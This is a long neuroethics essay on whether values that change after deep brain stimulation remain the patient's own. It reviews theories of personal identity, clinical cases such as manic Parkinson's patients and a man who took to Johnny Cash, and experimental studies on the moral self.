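# Criteria for Identity-Preserving Value Change under Cognitive Augmentation

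## What it means for changed values to remain a person's own

An identity-preserving value change is one after which a person's new values are still their own. Most ordinary changes of value meet this criterion. When a banker retrains as a nurse because her values have changed, nobody doubts that the new values are hers. This is less clear when the change follows a direct intervention on the brain. The best-studied example is deep brain stimulation (DBS), a treatment in which implanted electrodes deliver adjustable current to a chosen region deep in the brain. Some patients want different things after the treatment than they did before.

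Someone then has to decide whether to respect the new wants. Suppose a patient's doctors propose to turn the current down, and the patient refuses because life feels better with it up. One policy is to go by what the patient wants now, but the stimulation may have affected the patient's judgment of it. *Becoming more oneself?* (De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017), an interview study of 18 people who received DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder, compares this to drunkenness, which a drunk person is unlikely to see as a problem while it lasts. The opposite policy is to hold the patient to the old wants, but this would count successful treatment as damage, because people with psychiatric disorders seek treatment in order to feel, think and behave differently. The patient's consent to surgery doesn't settle the matter either. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation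 and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025), a review of 77 works on the ethics of such treatments, reports a worry that the self who consented may not be the self who lives with the result.

### Being the same person and having one's own values

Patients sometimes describe themselves after deep brain stimulation (DBS) as "a different person", which can mean two different things. One sense concerns numerical identity, which is being the same individual at two times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005), following the philosopher Marya Schechtman, frames this as the reidentification question: what makes the person in the clinic today the same individual as the one who signed the consent form last year?

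Biological accounts hold that a person persists as long as the same living human animal does. Psychological accounts, which descend from John Locke, are instead based on psychological connectedness, the degree to which memories, intentions, beliefs and character carry over directly from one time to another. Derek Parfit, whose version dominates the literature on deep brain stimulation (DBS), counts connectedness as strong if the number of direct connections from one day to the next is at least half of what is normal for almost anybody in real life. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A later person is the same as an earlier one if such a chain links them and no other successor has an equal claim to be that earlier person.

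Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, finds it highly unlikely that stimulation would threaten numerical identity on either a biological or a psychological account. The human animal plainly survives. A patient could also become impulsive and lose interest in old friends within a week, yet keep far more than half of the usual psychological connections, including language, childhood memories and everyday beliefs. Severe dementia might break psychological continuity, but a change of voltage almost certainly would not.

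Numerical identity matters a great deal when it fails, because nobody is then left to anticipate the future or answer for the past. But its persistence is not enough to show that a person's changed wants are their own. A man in a manic episode is numerically the same man he was last week, yet his doctors have good reason not to treat his spending plans as his settled wishes.

Whether changed values remain a person's own is part of what Schechtman calls the characterization question, which asks what beliefs, values, desires and other features make someone the person they are. *Personal Identity Theory*, a chapter from a bioethics textbook, uses the term narrative identity for a person's self-conception, including an implicit autobiography and the person's most central values. This is the identity at stake in an identity crisis, such as when an adolescent asks "Who am I?"

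Most authors on brain stimulation mean identity in this sense, which some of their critics have missed. Sabine Müller and two co-authors attacked the whole debate as contentious metaphysics that endangers patients, because some theories of identity would weaken the authority of patients' written instructions for their own future care. Nyholm (2017), in *Is the Personal Identity Debate a “Threat” to Neurosurgical Patients?*, replied that much of what they attacked concerns what people value, how they interpret themselves, and what life stories they make out of their choices, rather than metaphysics. Nyholm seems right, because the patients who prompted the debate were not wondering whether they had ceased to exist, although some authors do ask whether stimulation could break psychological continuity.

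As Pugh points out, narrative identity presupposes numerical identity, because nobody can have a life story that includes a period when they did not exist. The patient is still numerically the same person after the operation, so it makes sense to say that losing her central values harmed *her*.

### Values, dispositions and moods

Values are only one of the things that can change in a patient. A value is something a person treats as a reason for choosing and would defend on reflection. A disposition is a stable tendency to feel, want or act in a certain way, such as impulsiveness or sociability. Moods are temporary, and habits can last for decades without anyone having to defend them.

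The contrast between wanting and valuing owes much to the philosopher Gary Watson. In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson describes a person's values as roughly the principles and ends they would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as making for a good and defensible life. A smoker who is trying to quit wants the next cigarette but does not value it. Similarly, if stimulation after surgery leaves a patient with a craving to gamble, she has a new desire, but whether she also has a new value depends on whether she would stand by it.

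Psychologists divide the territory in another way. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, adopt a model by the psychologists McAdams and Pals that sorts personality into three layers:

- Dispositional traits are broad tendencies that hold across times and situations. The best known are the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness.
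- Characteristic adaptations vary with a person's circumstances, social roles and stage of life. They include goals and values, and also styles of attachment and social attitudes.
- Narrative identity is the life story a person constructs to connect past, present and imagined future. (The psychologists' use of the term is narrower than the philosophers', who often put central values into it as well.)

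The question of ownership applies most directly to the middle layer, but not everything in that layer is a value in the philosophers' sense. It also includes prejudices, which many people would disown if they noticed them, and goals, which can change while the values behind them stay the same. Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, describe patients with Parkinson's disease who re-ranked the symptoms they most wanted to control as DBS brought some of those symptoms under control. It would be odd to call it a change of values when a patient stops ranking tremor first because the tremor has gone away.

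Wilt and colleagues found that research on personality after DBS has mostly measured traits, with little work on goals and values and less on life stories. Finding no change on a trait questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a patient's values survived. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, a study of 49 patients and their care partners, patients named the characteristics that mattered to them, and many of these fell outside what standard measures cover.

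De Haan and colleagues drew a related distinction from their interviews, between conduct and outlook. Many participants had become more open and assertive but reported the same convictions as before. They had always found the same things annoying and only now dared to say so. This may explain why people with similar experiences gave opposite answers when asked whether they had changed as a person. Some may have been thinking of their conduct and others of their outlook. The distinction is probably less clear than de Haan and colleagues suggest. One participant told them that preserving a friendship used to matter more to her than her own feelings about it but no longer did, which looks like a change in her values as well as in how freely she speaks.

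### How deep brain stimulation reaches emotion and motivation

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon implants electrodes in the brain and connects them to a device much like a heart pacemaker. A clinician programs the strength, pulse width and frequency of the current, and the patient can switch the system on and off. Earlier operations for the same disorders permanently destroyed tissue, whereas the DBS team can try other settings or remove the system.

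For Parkinson's disease, the most common target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure on a circuit that controls movement. The circuit runs from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back. Wilt and colleagues describe a cognitive loop and two limbic loops that run parallel to it. The cognitive loop supports executive functions, including the regulation of emotion, and the limbic loops are involved in emotion and inhibition.

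These circuits lie very close together in the subthalamic nucleus. *Structural and Resting State Functional Connectivity of the Subthalamic Nucleus*, an imaging study, places the area for movement in the upper and outer two-thirds of the nucleus and the area for emotion, the smallest, at the inner tip. A second imaging study, *Confirmation of functional zones within the human subthalamic nucleus*, suggests that the zones may blend into one another. An electrode placed slightly off target, or a current that spreads slightly too far, can therefore reach circuits for emotion and motivation when the surgeon meant to treat a tremor. When clinicians treat obsessive-compulsive disorder, they target these circuits deliberately. De Haan's participants had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, which plays a part in reward.

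Kubu and colleagues argue that what people call personality change after DBS is often a side effect of this kind, which disappears once the team adjusts the settings, rather than an enduring change in how the patient feels, behaves and thinks. Many cases probably do fit that description. If a change vanishes when the current stops, that is good evidence that the stimulation caused it, but it doesn't show whether the change was the patient's own. Relief from compulsions can also vanish when the current stops, and most of de Haan's participants felt more themselves with that relief than without it. Nyholm describes the device as in effect a switch between modes of functioning, but that description doesn't settle which mode is the patient's own.

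Changes in a patient after deep brain stimulation may have causes other than the stimulation. Parkinson's disease can cause depression and apathy. The dopamine drugs that treat it can cause gambling and hypersexuality, and reducing the drugs after successful surgery can bring the apathy back. Recovery also changes people, however it comes about. Pugh sets aside the question of causes, arguing that a change can matter morally even if its history is uncertain. That is reasonable, but some accounts of ownership depend on how a change came about, so applying them requires knowing its history.

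### What a criterion has to do

After reviewing the available definitions of personality and identity, de Haan and colleagues concluded that a useful account must identify which changes concern the person as such and help determine whether a given change makes someone more or less themselves.

An account of personality change can easily fail to pick out the relevant changes. Matthis Synofzik and Thomas Schlaepfer count even low-level sensory and motor processes as part of personality, which makes a steadier hand a change of personality. De Haan and colleagues object that a notion including everything cannot be used to distinguish anything. An account can also be so flexible that it treats nearly any change as part of the same continuing self, and a clinician who relied on it would never have grounds to call an effect alien.

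It is even harder to tell whether a change makes people more or less themselves. Losing one's belief in God is a deep change on almost any view, but knowing this does not help to decide whether the loss came from honest reflection or was a side effect of electrical brain stimulation.

Whether patients like a change does not always match whether they see it as their own. In the interviews, some participants disliked their new assertiveness but took it to be who they really were, and de Haan and colleagues add that a welcome change could feel alien. Stimulation also sometimes induces hypomania, a state of abnormally raised mood in which patients may be very happy with changes that they later reject. These cases count against Synofzik and Schlaepfer's view that the only question of ethical weight is whether the patient likes the change.

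The answer can guide treatment. The team should adjust the device if a change is alien to the patient, but if the change is the patient's own, the patient and family may need help adjusting to it. De Haan and colleagues doubt that clinicians need a full theory to make this distinction. They suggest it may be enough to ask patients whether the changes fit them and to find out whether the family disagrees. That may work when everyone gives the same answer, but a therapist who hears yes from the patient and no from the spouse has to weigh the two, and it is hard to see how to do that without some idea of what would make one of them right.

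The main proposals use different criteria for whether changed values remain a person's own. One is based on how much of the mind carries over, or on whether its moral core does. Another appeals to authenticity, the fit between a value or trait and who the person really is, on some account of who that is. A third relies on endorsement, which means that the person reflectively accepts a desire, value or change as their own, whether before the change, after it, or both. A fourth relies on narrative continuity, which requires that the change can fit into one intelligible life story that the person can tell truthfully.

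All of these must explain estrangement, a patient's experience of not being, or not recognizing, oneself. Treating estrangement as a test in its own right would be a mistake. Pugh, drawing on interviews by Frederic Gilbert and colleagues, notes that some patients experience an involuntary change in character as a deterioration, and others as the return of something they had lost to the disease.

### Beyond the clinic

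People can describe a change in values as a return to themselves when it follows recovery from illness. Cognitive augmentation raises a person's mental abilities beyond their healthy level, by implant, drug, genetic or other means, so an augmented person whose values change cannot attribute the change to recovery. *Personal Identity Theory* contains an argument that enhancing an existing person's mind leaves numerical identity intact, since the same animal and the same capacity for consciousness survive, but is likely to alter narrative identity.

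An idealized model is a real or imagined representation of a person as they would be with more knowledge, better reasoning or more time to reflect, which someone consults about what the person would want. The person need not change. But the model's answers may reflect the values of a better-informed stranger instead of the person's own, and the person may not know enough to tell.

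## Patients whose dispositions changed after brain stimulation

### Two men with mania

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease who could have either his judgment or his movement, but not both. Three years after he began treatment with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, the stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas about himself and ran up serious debts. A mood-stabilising drug did not help, and his doctors considered him mentally incompetent, meaning unable to make his own decisions.

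When the team adjusted the stimulation, his mood became normal and his insight and judgment came back, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. The team found no setting between the two states. His only options were to live in a nursing home with a clear mind and a severe disability, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks tolerably well.

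After a long ethical evaluation, the team asked the patient to choose while his stimulation was off, because they judged him competent in that state. He chose the psychiatric ward, and the regional psychiatric hospital admitted him under a legal commitment. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, point out that he had to decide while suffering from the symptoms he wanted to escape. They use the case to warn doctors against assuming that patients always decide best with the device on.

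His choice shows that, when lucid, he cared more about being able to move than about staying competent, but not that he accepted the plans he made while manic as his own. People often put up with a drug's side effects without thinking those effects express who they are.

The Dutch patient became lucid when his doctors changed the stimulation, but this does not always happen. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a 64-year-old factory supervisor with Parkinson's disease and a history of mild to moderate depression. He had been gregarious, but withdrew from people after his diagnosis. Surgeons placed electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus on both sides of his brain, and his mood lifted as soon as the stimulation began. "I look forward to the day," he told interviewers six months later. His wife, who used to worry about him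 sitting in front of the television or lying in bed, was glad that he now spent his days fishing or with friends. He had also become more verbally aggressive, though he thought this had always been in him. He and his wife strongly resisted any further adjustment, and he was afraid of becoming depressed again.

Nine months after the operation, the team switched on a second contact on the right-hand electrode to treat remaining symptoms on his left side. A week after he went home, his family reported that he was preoccupied with gambling and constantly irritable. He refused to come back for an adjustment. The police then stopped him for dangerous driving, and a psychiatric assessment found him floridly manic. He believed that his clinicians were plotting with senior police officers to ruin his reputation and that his wife was involved, and he threatened to kill her.

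When the team turned the device off, his movement symptoms returned at once, but the mania went on for six weeks, during which he was an involuntary patient taking lithium and an antipsychotic. He and his family then asked for the device back. The team slowly raised the current to its earlier level, and his good mood returned without the mania. He never accepted that he had been psychiatrically ill, or that the stimulation had anything to do with the episode.

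A computer model of the current supports the view that the stimulation caused the change. In the model, current from one of the two active contacts on the right reached about 85% of the part of the nucleus involved in emotion, but only about 13% of the part involved in movement.

This case shows the limits of turning off stimulation to test whether it caused a change. Clinicians who asked only whether the mania stopped with the current would have wrongly concluded that the stimulation had not caused it. The nine good months are harder to classify than the mania. His psychiatrist noted a consistent, mild elevation of mood throughout that time, while the patient and his wife saw a sociable man who had recovered from depression, and both descriptions could be correct.

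### Patient 04

Unlike these two men, Patient 04 in *I Miss Being Me* (Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues, 2017) complained of having lost herself. She was one of 17 Australians with Parkinson's disease whom the researchers interviewed about life with deep brain stimulation (DBS). She was 52 at the second of her two operations, and her electrodes were most likely in the subthalamic nucleus, the usual target for the disease.

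After brain surgery, one patient developed mania and attempted suicide. She also became much more impulsive and could not control her temper. She experienced some of the change as strength. Nine days after the surgery, she walked ten kilometres to an appointment and on the way bought a backless dress, completely unlike her usual clothes.

Fourteen months after the operation, Patient 04 told interviewers, "I can't be the real me anymore." She described the person she had been since the operation as someone she was observing from outside. But she also said that she was who she was now, just not "the me that went into the surgery". Her family told her that they grieved for the old her. Her children said they did not recognize her, because she was so impulsive and kept changing her mind. Most of the other patients had come to treat the device as part of their bodies or forgot about it, but she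 hated hers and wished she could pull it out.

It is unclear whether different settings would have helped her, and Gilbert and colleagues do not attribute changes like hers to the current alone.

Another woman in the study, Patient 07, had a much shorter episode with a more obvious cause. While clinicians were calibrating her device, she started walking to where her husband was, a journey that would have taken her days. She said afterwards that she hadn't been herself and had known it at the time. But unlike Patient 04, she had an explanation. She knew that the clinicians had turned up the current that day, and therefore that they could fix it.

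### Three patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder

The next three patients all took part in the Dutch interviews by de Haan and colleagues, and all had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens.

"Adrian" had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder since he was 13. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) calls him "Mr. B." At 59, he feared uncertainty and anything illogical, hoarded things and constantly sought reassurance. Within six months of treatment, which included behavioural therapy, his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild).

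His manner changed much faster than that. He recalled that a few minutes after the current came on, someone in the room asked whether he had noticed that he was completely different. He hadn't, but when he thought about it he agreed. He began to call himself "Adrian-2". He was open and spontaneous, and he enjoyed the birthday parties and dinners he could now go to with his wife. He believed he was becoming the man he would have been without the disorder, partly because some of his new habits reminded him of his father.

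About half a year after the operation, the patient heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He had listened to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs for decades, but now he played Cash almost exclusively and bought all his CDs and DVDs. He would pace the room to the music, feeling like the hero of a film. When his stimulators ran down or accidentally turned off, he went back to his old favourites without noticing.

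Mantione and colleagues take this as a sign that the stimulation directly caused the new taste. They also consider an indirect effect, in which Cash's music appealed to him because it suited his new confidence. Discover Magazine suggested that any effective treatment for his disorder might have had the same result, and called the story about the batteries essentially an anecdote. The evidence may be slightly stronger than that, because *The 'Johnny Cash' compulsion*, another report on the patient, mentions a phase of treatment with sham stimulation in which nobody involved was supposed to know whether the current was on. Still, this is a single case, and a preference for one singer is easy to notice and overinterpret.

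His wife was happy that he suffered less, but she felt he was not the man she had married. He talked to strangers in the street and in shops and did not notice when he annoyed people. With friends, he talked at length about the latest research on brain stimulation and hardly asked about their lives. She was often embarrassed and became less keen to go out with him. The team tried other settings, but the compulsions came back immediately, so the couple had to choose between the disorder and the strain on their marriage.

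"Janet" also lost a large part of her symptoms, but she herself disliked the other changes. She had always loved reading, but could no longer concentrate on a magazine. She had liked to paint and felt she had lost her creativity. She spoke her mind more easily and lost friends over it, some of whom felt she wasn't Janet anymore. Her mother had died shortly before the operation, and Janet thought her mother would have recognized her only by her body.

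She was most bothered that other people mattered less to her. She used to listen to everyone and try to help, but now she waited to see whether someone else would step in. Janet told the interviewers that she no longer put preserving a friendship above her own feelings. She said that if she ended up with no friends, there was nothing she could do about it.

When the interviewer asked Janet whether this was really her, she doubted it at first. A little later she said she was probably more like the person she was now, but wasn't used to it yet. She thought the disorder had made her adapt too much to others. This is a reasonable explanation for her bluntness, and perhaps for her helping less. It does not explain why she could no longer read a magazine, which makes it harder to see all of the changes as one recovery. Trying other stimulation settings might have separated the changes, but her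 published interview does not mention such a trial.

A third participant, whom de Haan and colleagues call P17, did get new settings. Her sexual desire had increased so much that she felt as if someone else were standing next to her and having the desires. She explained that she did want sex, but not every day. After her therapist adjusted the device, she said, "now it's me again".

After the adjustment, P17 still had a short temper and could not do as many things at once as before. She was the only one of the 18 participants who felt that the treatment had made her less herself overall. She had first blamed her existing personality problems. Then a therapist who had known her since she was 15 remarked that the behaviour had not really been part of her before, which confirmed what she already felt. Unlike Adrian, she had someone who had known her before the operation and agreed with her.

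### The epilepsy patient who lost her implant

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, felt that her implant had become part of her. The device monitored her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was coming, but it did not stimulate her brain. Gilbert and others, who interviewed six volunteers from the same trial, explain that a warning allowed patients to take medication or get somewhere safe. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a *New Yorker* article, describes Leggett getting her first warning at the hairdresser's. She had about fifteen minutes, enough time to go home and get into bed.

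The article reports that the implant made her feel like an entirely new person, because she had never before had a self she could trust. "We became one," she said of the device. But she could not keep it after the trial ended. A BMJ blog post dates the removal to 2013 and says that trial agreements usually do not provide for maintaining an implant afterwards, so patients may have to give it up.

In quotations that jmason.ie (2024) reproduces from *MIT Technology Review*, Leggett said she would have done anything to keep the device. She said she had never felt as safe since, and was no longer the "happy, outgoing, confident woman" she had been. She described losing a part of herself that she could rely on, and years later she still cried about it. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook published a report on her case in 2023. According to the Star-Telegram, they argued that removing the device violated a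 person's right to mental integrity.

Leggett became confident because she had good information about her own brain and could act on it, much as a person with diabetes might after getting a reliable glucose monitor. No current acted on her mood, so her confidence can't have been a direct electrical effect. She became estranged from herself when her device was removed, whereas Patient 04 became estranged after hers was implanted. A rule that treats the person without the implant as the real one would contradict Leggett's own account of herself.

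### Ms. L., who was probably not a real patient

None of these patients reported new political or religious convictions. Authors cite "Ms. L.", the subject of *It's Like It's Not Her Anymore* (2016), as the example of such a change. She is a shy woman of 31 with severe Tourette syndrome, a disorder that causes involuntary movements and sounds. She spends her time with her husband and a few friends, mostly watching cooking shows. A surgeon, Dr. Impf, places electrodes in the basal ganglia on both sides of her brain. Her tics improve for 15 weeks and then partly return. Changing the settings does not help, and when her doctors lower or stop the current, the tics come back in full. She finds them harder to bear than before because she has "felt a new way" and doesn't want to go back.

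In the rest of Shaw and colleagues' story, Ms. L. becomes much more outgoing, and her family notices that her political and religious views have changed. They feel she is no longer herself and ask to have the device removed. She says she feels "really great" and prefers the way she is now.

Ms. L. was most likely invented, or at least adapted, for ethical discussion. The *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* printed her story on a single page as "The Case", with no named author or clinical source, in a special issue that also carried commentaries on it. One commentary, *Unexpected Benefits that Challenge the Orthodoxy of DBS Outcomes* (2016), says that a fair opinion would require a much richer understanding of what the people involved thought than was available. The story could still be based on a real patient. But a reader could easily mistake it for clinical evidence, because Beasley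 (2016), in another commentary, *Old Self vs. New Self*, discusses Ms. L. much like any patient, and Shaw and colleagues refer to a "case study". Her story should not count as evidence that stimulation changes anyone's politics or religion.

The story is still useful as a thought experiment. Shaw and colleagues report that discussion of the case favoured the explanation that relief from tics freed sides of her personality that the disorder had suppressed. That could explain why she became more outgoing, although the partial return of the tics makes it somewhat less convincing. It is harder to see how it would explain a change of religion.

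### Mood, conduct, taste and values

Mood changed most in the two men with mania. The Dutch patient's debts and the factory supervisor's gambling came from new wants, but those wants arose in an abnormal state that also impaired the men's judgment. The Dutch patient regained his insight once his mood was normal. Leggett's confidence also depended partly on her mood, but it came from being able to rely on herself, and her judgment was intact.

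Changes in conduct are the most common in these accounts, and often the ones that other people mind most. Examples include Patient 04's impulsiveness, Adrian's chattiness and P17's short temper. Such changes can leave a person's values intact. Adrian may have cared about his friends as much as ever, even though he asked them no questions.

Adrian's love of Johnny Cash is a change of taste. He did not need to defend it on reflection, and nobody thought it was wrong of him to stop preferring the Rolling Stones. The change would matter more as evidence about how the brain works. If stimulating a reward area of the brain can replace a preference held for forty years, it might also affect values, to the extent that they depend on what a person finds rewarding. But Adrian's case does not show that stimulation affected his values.

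Of the real patients, Janet comes closest to a change in values. Before the stimulation, she treated her friendships as a reason to hold back her feelings, and afterwards she did not. But her story can be read in two other ways. If she had been accommodating only because the disorder made her anxious, keeping the peace may never have been one of her values. And if the stimulation dulled her interest in people along with her interest in books, she may have lost some of her capacity to care without changing her mind about what is worth caring about. She said she did not like being less interested in others, which favours the second reading because it suggests that she still thought they were worth caring about.

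## The view that enough of the mind, or its moral core, must remain

One way to judge whether changed values still belong to a person is by how much of the person's mind carried over. A banker who becomes a nurse keeps nearly all her memories, attachments, habits and beliefs, so it is easy to see her new ambition as hers. If an operation replaced most of these overnight, it would be much harder to call her new values her own.

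This view does not require a hidden self behind the memories and attitudes that make up a mind, and it allows people to grow up, convert or recover from an illness without becoming someone else. Unlike an all-or-nothing notion of identity, it can also account for differences of degree. At seventy, a woman may feel only loosely connected to the seventeen-year-old she was when she stole a car, but closely connected to the person she was at sixty-nine.

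### Counting connections

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit counts memories among the direct connections between a person at two times. This could be circular, because people can only remember their own experiences. Parfit avoids the problem by using quasi-memory. As Holmen (2022) explains in *A Note on Psychological Continuity Theories of Identity and Neurointerventions*, someone quasi-remembers an event if they seem to remember it, somebody experienced it, and the apparent memory depends on that experience in the right causal way. The person who had the experience need not be the person who quasi-remembers it.

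Connectedness can fall to zero while continuity, the chain of strong connections from one time to the next, stays unbroken. Holmen shows this with two imaginary programmes for changing a criminal offender whose connections to his past fall into four equal groups. The sweeping programme replaces all four groups in one session, while the gradual programme replaces one group per session. Each gradual session preserves three quarters of his connections, above Parfit's threshold of half, so he is strongly connected from each stage to the next. But he keeps only half of his original connections after the second session, a quarter after the third and none after the fourth. On Parfit's account of identity, the sweeping programme destroys the offender and the gradual one does not, even though both produce a man with the same mind.

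Ordinary lives contain similar chains, since a woman of ninety may have very little in common with the child she was at six. The chain may be enough to make them the same person, but we can infer little from it about whether they share any values. Connectedness is more useful for judging that, because it depends on a direct comparison between the child and the woman.

Even so, simply counting connections gives odd results. Adrian's switch from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash might break about as many connections as Janet's no longer putting friendships above her own feelings, yet Janet's change seems to matter far more to who she is. An example from Parfit, which Tobia (2015) later turned into an experiment in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, shows the same problem. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants.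 Because he fears his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and only his wife's consent will allow him to revoke it. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. Yet by a simple count, he would have lost only a handful of connections out of many thousands.

### Attitudes that hold up other attitudes

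Witt, Kuhn and colleagues (2011), in *Deep Brain Stimulation and the Search for Identity*, try to explain why some changes count for more by dividing a person's attitudes into a core and a periphery. An attitude belongs to the core if many other attitudes depend on it and would change along with it. They compare core attitudes to the load-bearing walls of a building, which, unlike ordinary partitions, can't be removed without bringing the building down.

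A woman who believes in God prays every morning, gives a tenth of her income to her church, has forgiven her brother because she thinks God requires it, and expects to see her dead father again. If she comes to believe there is no God, she loses her reason to pray and her hope of meeting her father. She must also find another reason to give the money and forgive her brother, or stop. By contrast, when Adrian lost his taste for the Rolling Stones, he bought different CDs. As far as anyone reported, nothing else he believed or cared about had depended on the old taste.

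What an attitude is about doesn't determine how central it is. Someone who goes to church out of habit might lose their faith and hardly notice, while a professional musician's change of taste could affect their work, friendships and plans. An attitude can also fit well with the core without being part of it. Witt and colleagues describe Sheila, who loves her grandmother and, after passing a flower shop, wants to buy her roses. The wish fits her love, but if she learns that her grandmother dislikes flowers, she will drop the wish and love her just as much.

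The model is harder to apply to the real patient with whom Witt and colleagues begin. She was a 38-year-old journalist who had lived with Parkinson's disease for 30 years and said that fighting it gave meaning to her life. Six months after surgery, her movement problems had improved by 75%, but she was not satisfied. After 18 months, she could no longer work and had lost interest in her family. "I don't recognize myself anymore," she said. Perhaps her other attitudes depended on the fight against the disease, and the treatment removed their support by making the fight less necessary. But apathy, which Parkinson's disease can also cause, could have weakened all her interests at once, even if none depended on another. In that case, she changed profoundly, but not because she lost a single core attitude.

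Witt and colleagues admit that they still need a criterion for what makes an attitude core, and de Haan and colleagues ask how many beliefs and desires must change along with an attitude for it to count as core. There may be no sharp answer, but this is not a serious problem for a view that already deals in degrees, because an attitude could be more or less central according to how much depends on it. Centrality is harder to measure in patients, because standard personality questionnaires record how strongly someone shows each trait but not which attitudes depend on which. Witt and colleagues therefore recommend adding interviews with patients and their caregivers.

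### Moral character as the core

Psychologists have looked for the core by asking people which changes would make someone a different person. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online studies with American participants, who judged moral traits the most important to identity in all five.

In the first study, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident in 2049. Depending on the version, Jim either comes through unchanged or loses one thing: his ability to recognize objects, his memories, all his desires, or his moral conscience. Participants rated their agreement that he was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when nothing changed, 2.7 when he could not recognize objects, 3.7 when he lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his conscience.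 Losing all desires is also a large mental change, so the amount of change does not easily explain why losing his conscience had the greatest effect.

The second study had 209 people imagine pills that each removed one trait. They rated how much a person would change, from 0% (the same person) to 100% (completely different). Moral traits averaged 61% and personality traits 52%, while desires, memories and perception averaged between 37% and 41%. Losing religious piety scored 52% and losing the enjoyment of rock music 29%, which fits the contrast between the believer and Adrian. But losing shyness scored 57% and losing traumatic memories 66%, so the categories overlap despite their different averages. *Putting your money where your self is* points out that the line between moral and other traits is also somewhat ambiguous. Strohminger and Nichols count conscientiousness as moral, although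 it is one of the Big Five personality traits.

In one study, 318 people imagined a man's soul moving into a new body. They thought his moral traits were the most likely to move with it, whether or not they believed in souls. In another, 118 people chose which trait in each of several pairs would survive reincarnation. They picked honesty 89% of the time it was offered and intelligence 38% of the time.

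The last study was closer to everyday life. Seventy-nine people imagined meeting a friend again after 40 years and rated how much various changes would affect his true self. Ratings averaged 62% for moral changes, 45% for personality, 36% for memory and 31% for preferences.

FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful replication by Feldman and Wong in 2025. However, Taylor, Kalbach and Rose concluded from three studies that a person's purpose directly affects judgments of identity, but their moral character does not. If they are right, the core-periphery model may explain people's judgments better than the moral-self view, since many of a person's plans and habits can depend on a single purpose.

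All of these participants judged imaginary people. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied changes in real patients with neurodegenerative diseases by recruiting 248 people through online support groups for patients' families and friends. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy, honesty and social restraint, and 114 had Alzheimer's disease. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement and served as a comparison. Three quarters of the respondents were the patient's spouse or partner. Respondents rated how much the patient had changed on 15 moral and 15 non-moral traits, and answered four questions about identity, such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

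When they rated from 1 to 5 how far the patient was still the same person underneath, the average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's disease and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases impaired daily life about equally, so general disability doesn't explain the difference. In a statistical model of all the patients, moral change was by far the best predictor of perceived identity change, with a standardized coefficient of 0.73. This means that one standard deviation more moral change went with 0.73 standard deviations more perceived identity change, if the other symptoms stayed the same. Language problems had a coefficient of 0.15, and memory loss and changes in non-moral traits had almost no effect.

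In a separate model of the Alzheimer's patients, memory loss had a coefficient of 0.28, which was not statistically significant. With only 114 patients, this is weak evidence that memory doesn't matter. Moreover, the same person rated both the patient's morals and identity at a single point in time. A wife who feels that she is living with a stranger may also judge him less loyal and less kind than an outsider would.

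Still, the findings help explain what happened in some families of patients with brain stimulation. Adrian seemed like a different man to his wife, who was bothered largely by how he treated other people. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people track moral character because it shows who will make a good friend, partner or colleague. That would give a wife good reason to care about such a change, but it would not show that her husband's new attitudes belong to someone else. Strohminger and Nichols also suggest that losing one's memories may matter more to oneself than to other people, so patients and families may be using different standards.

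### Changes for the worse and for the better

Most of the changes in the dementia study were presumably for the worse. Tobia tested whether the direction of a change affects judgments of identity, using versions of the story of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his skull in 1848. Historians dispute how much he changed. Half of the 140 participants read about a kind Phineas who became cruel, and the other half read about a cruel Phineas who became kind. They then rated whether he was the same person, from 1 (the same) to 7 (a different person who had replaced him). The average rating was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind.

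Tobia found the same pattern with Parfit's Russian. Another 140 people read either the original story or a reversed one, in which a young man opposed to socialism wants to keep the land and later decides to give it away. The averages were 3.63 for the original and 2.85 for the reversal. Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* adds a case about John, who takes part in a research project and then needs brain surgery. Participants decided whether the man who woke up was still John and could therefore have John's research data destroyed. They were less willing to agree if the surgery had made him cruel (3.80) than if it had made him kind (2.77).

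These differences are moderate, and all the averages are below the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned towards "the same person" even when someone became cruel. But the two versions of each story involve equally large changes, so the differences are evidence against the idea that people judge only by the amount of change.

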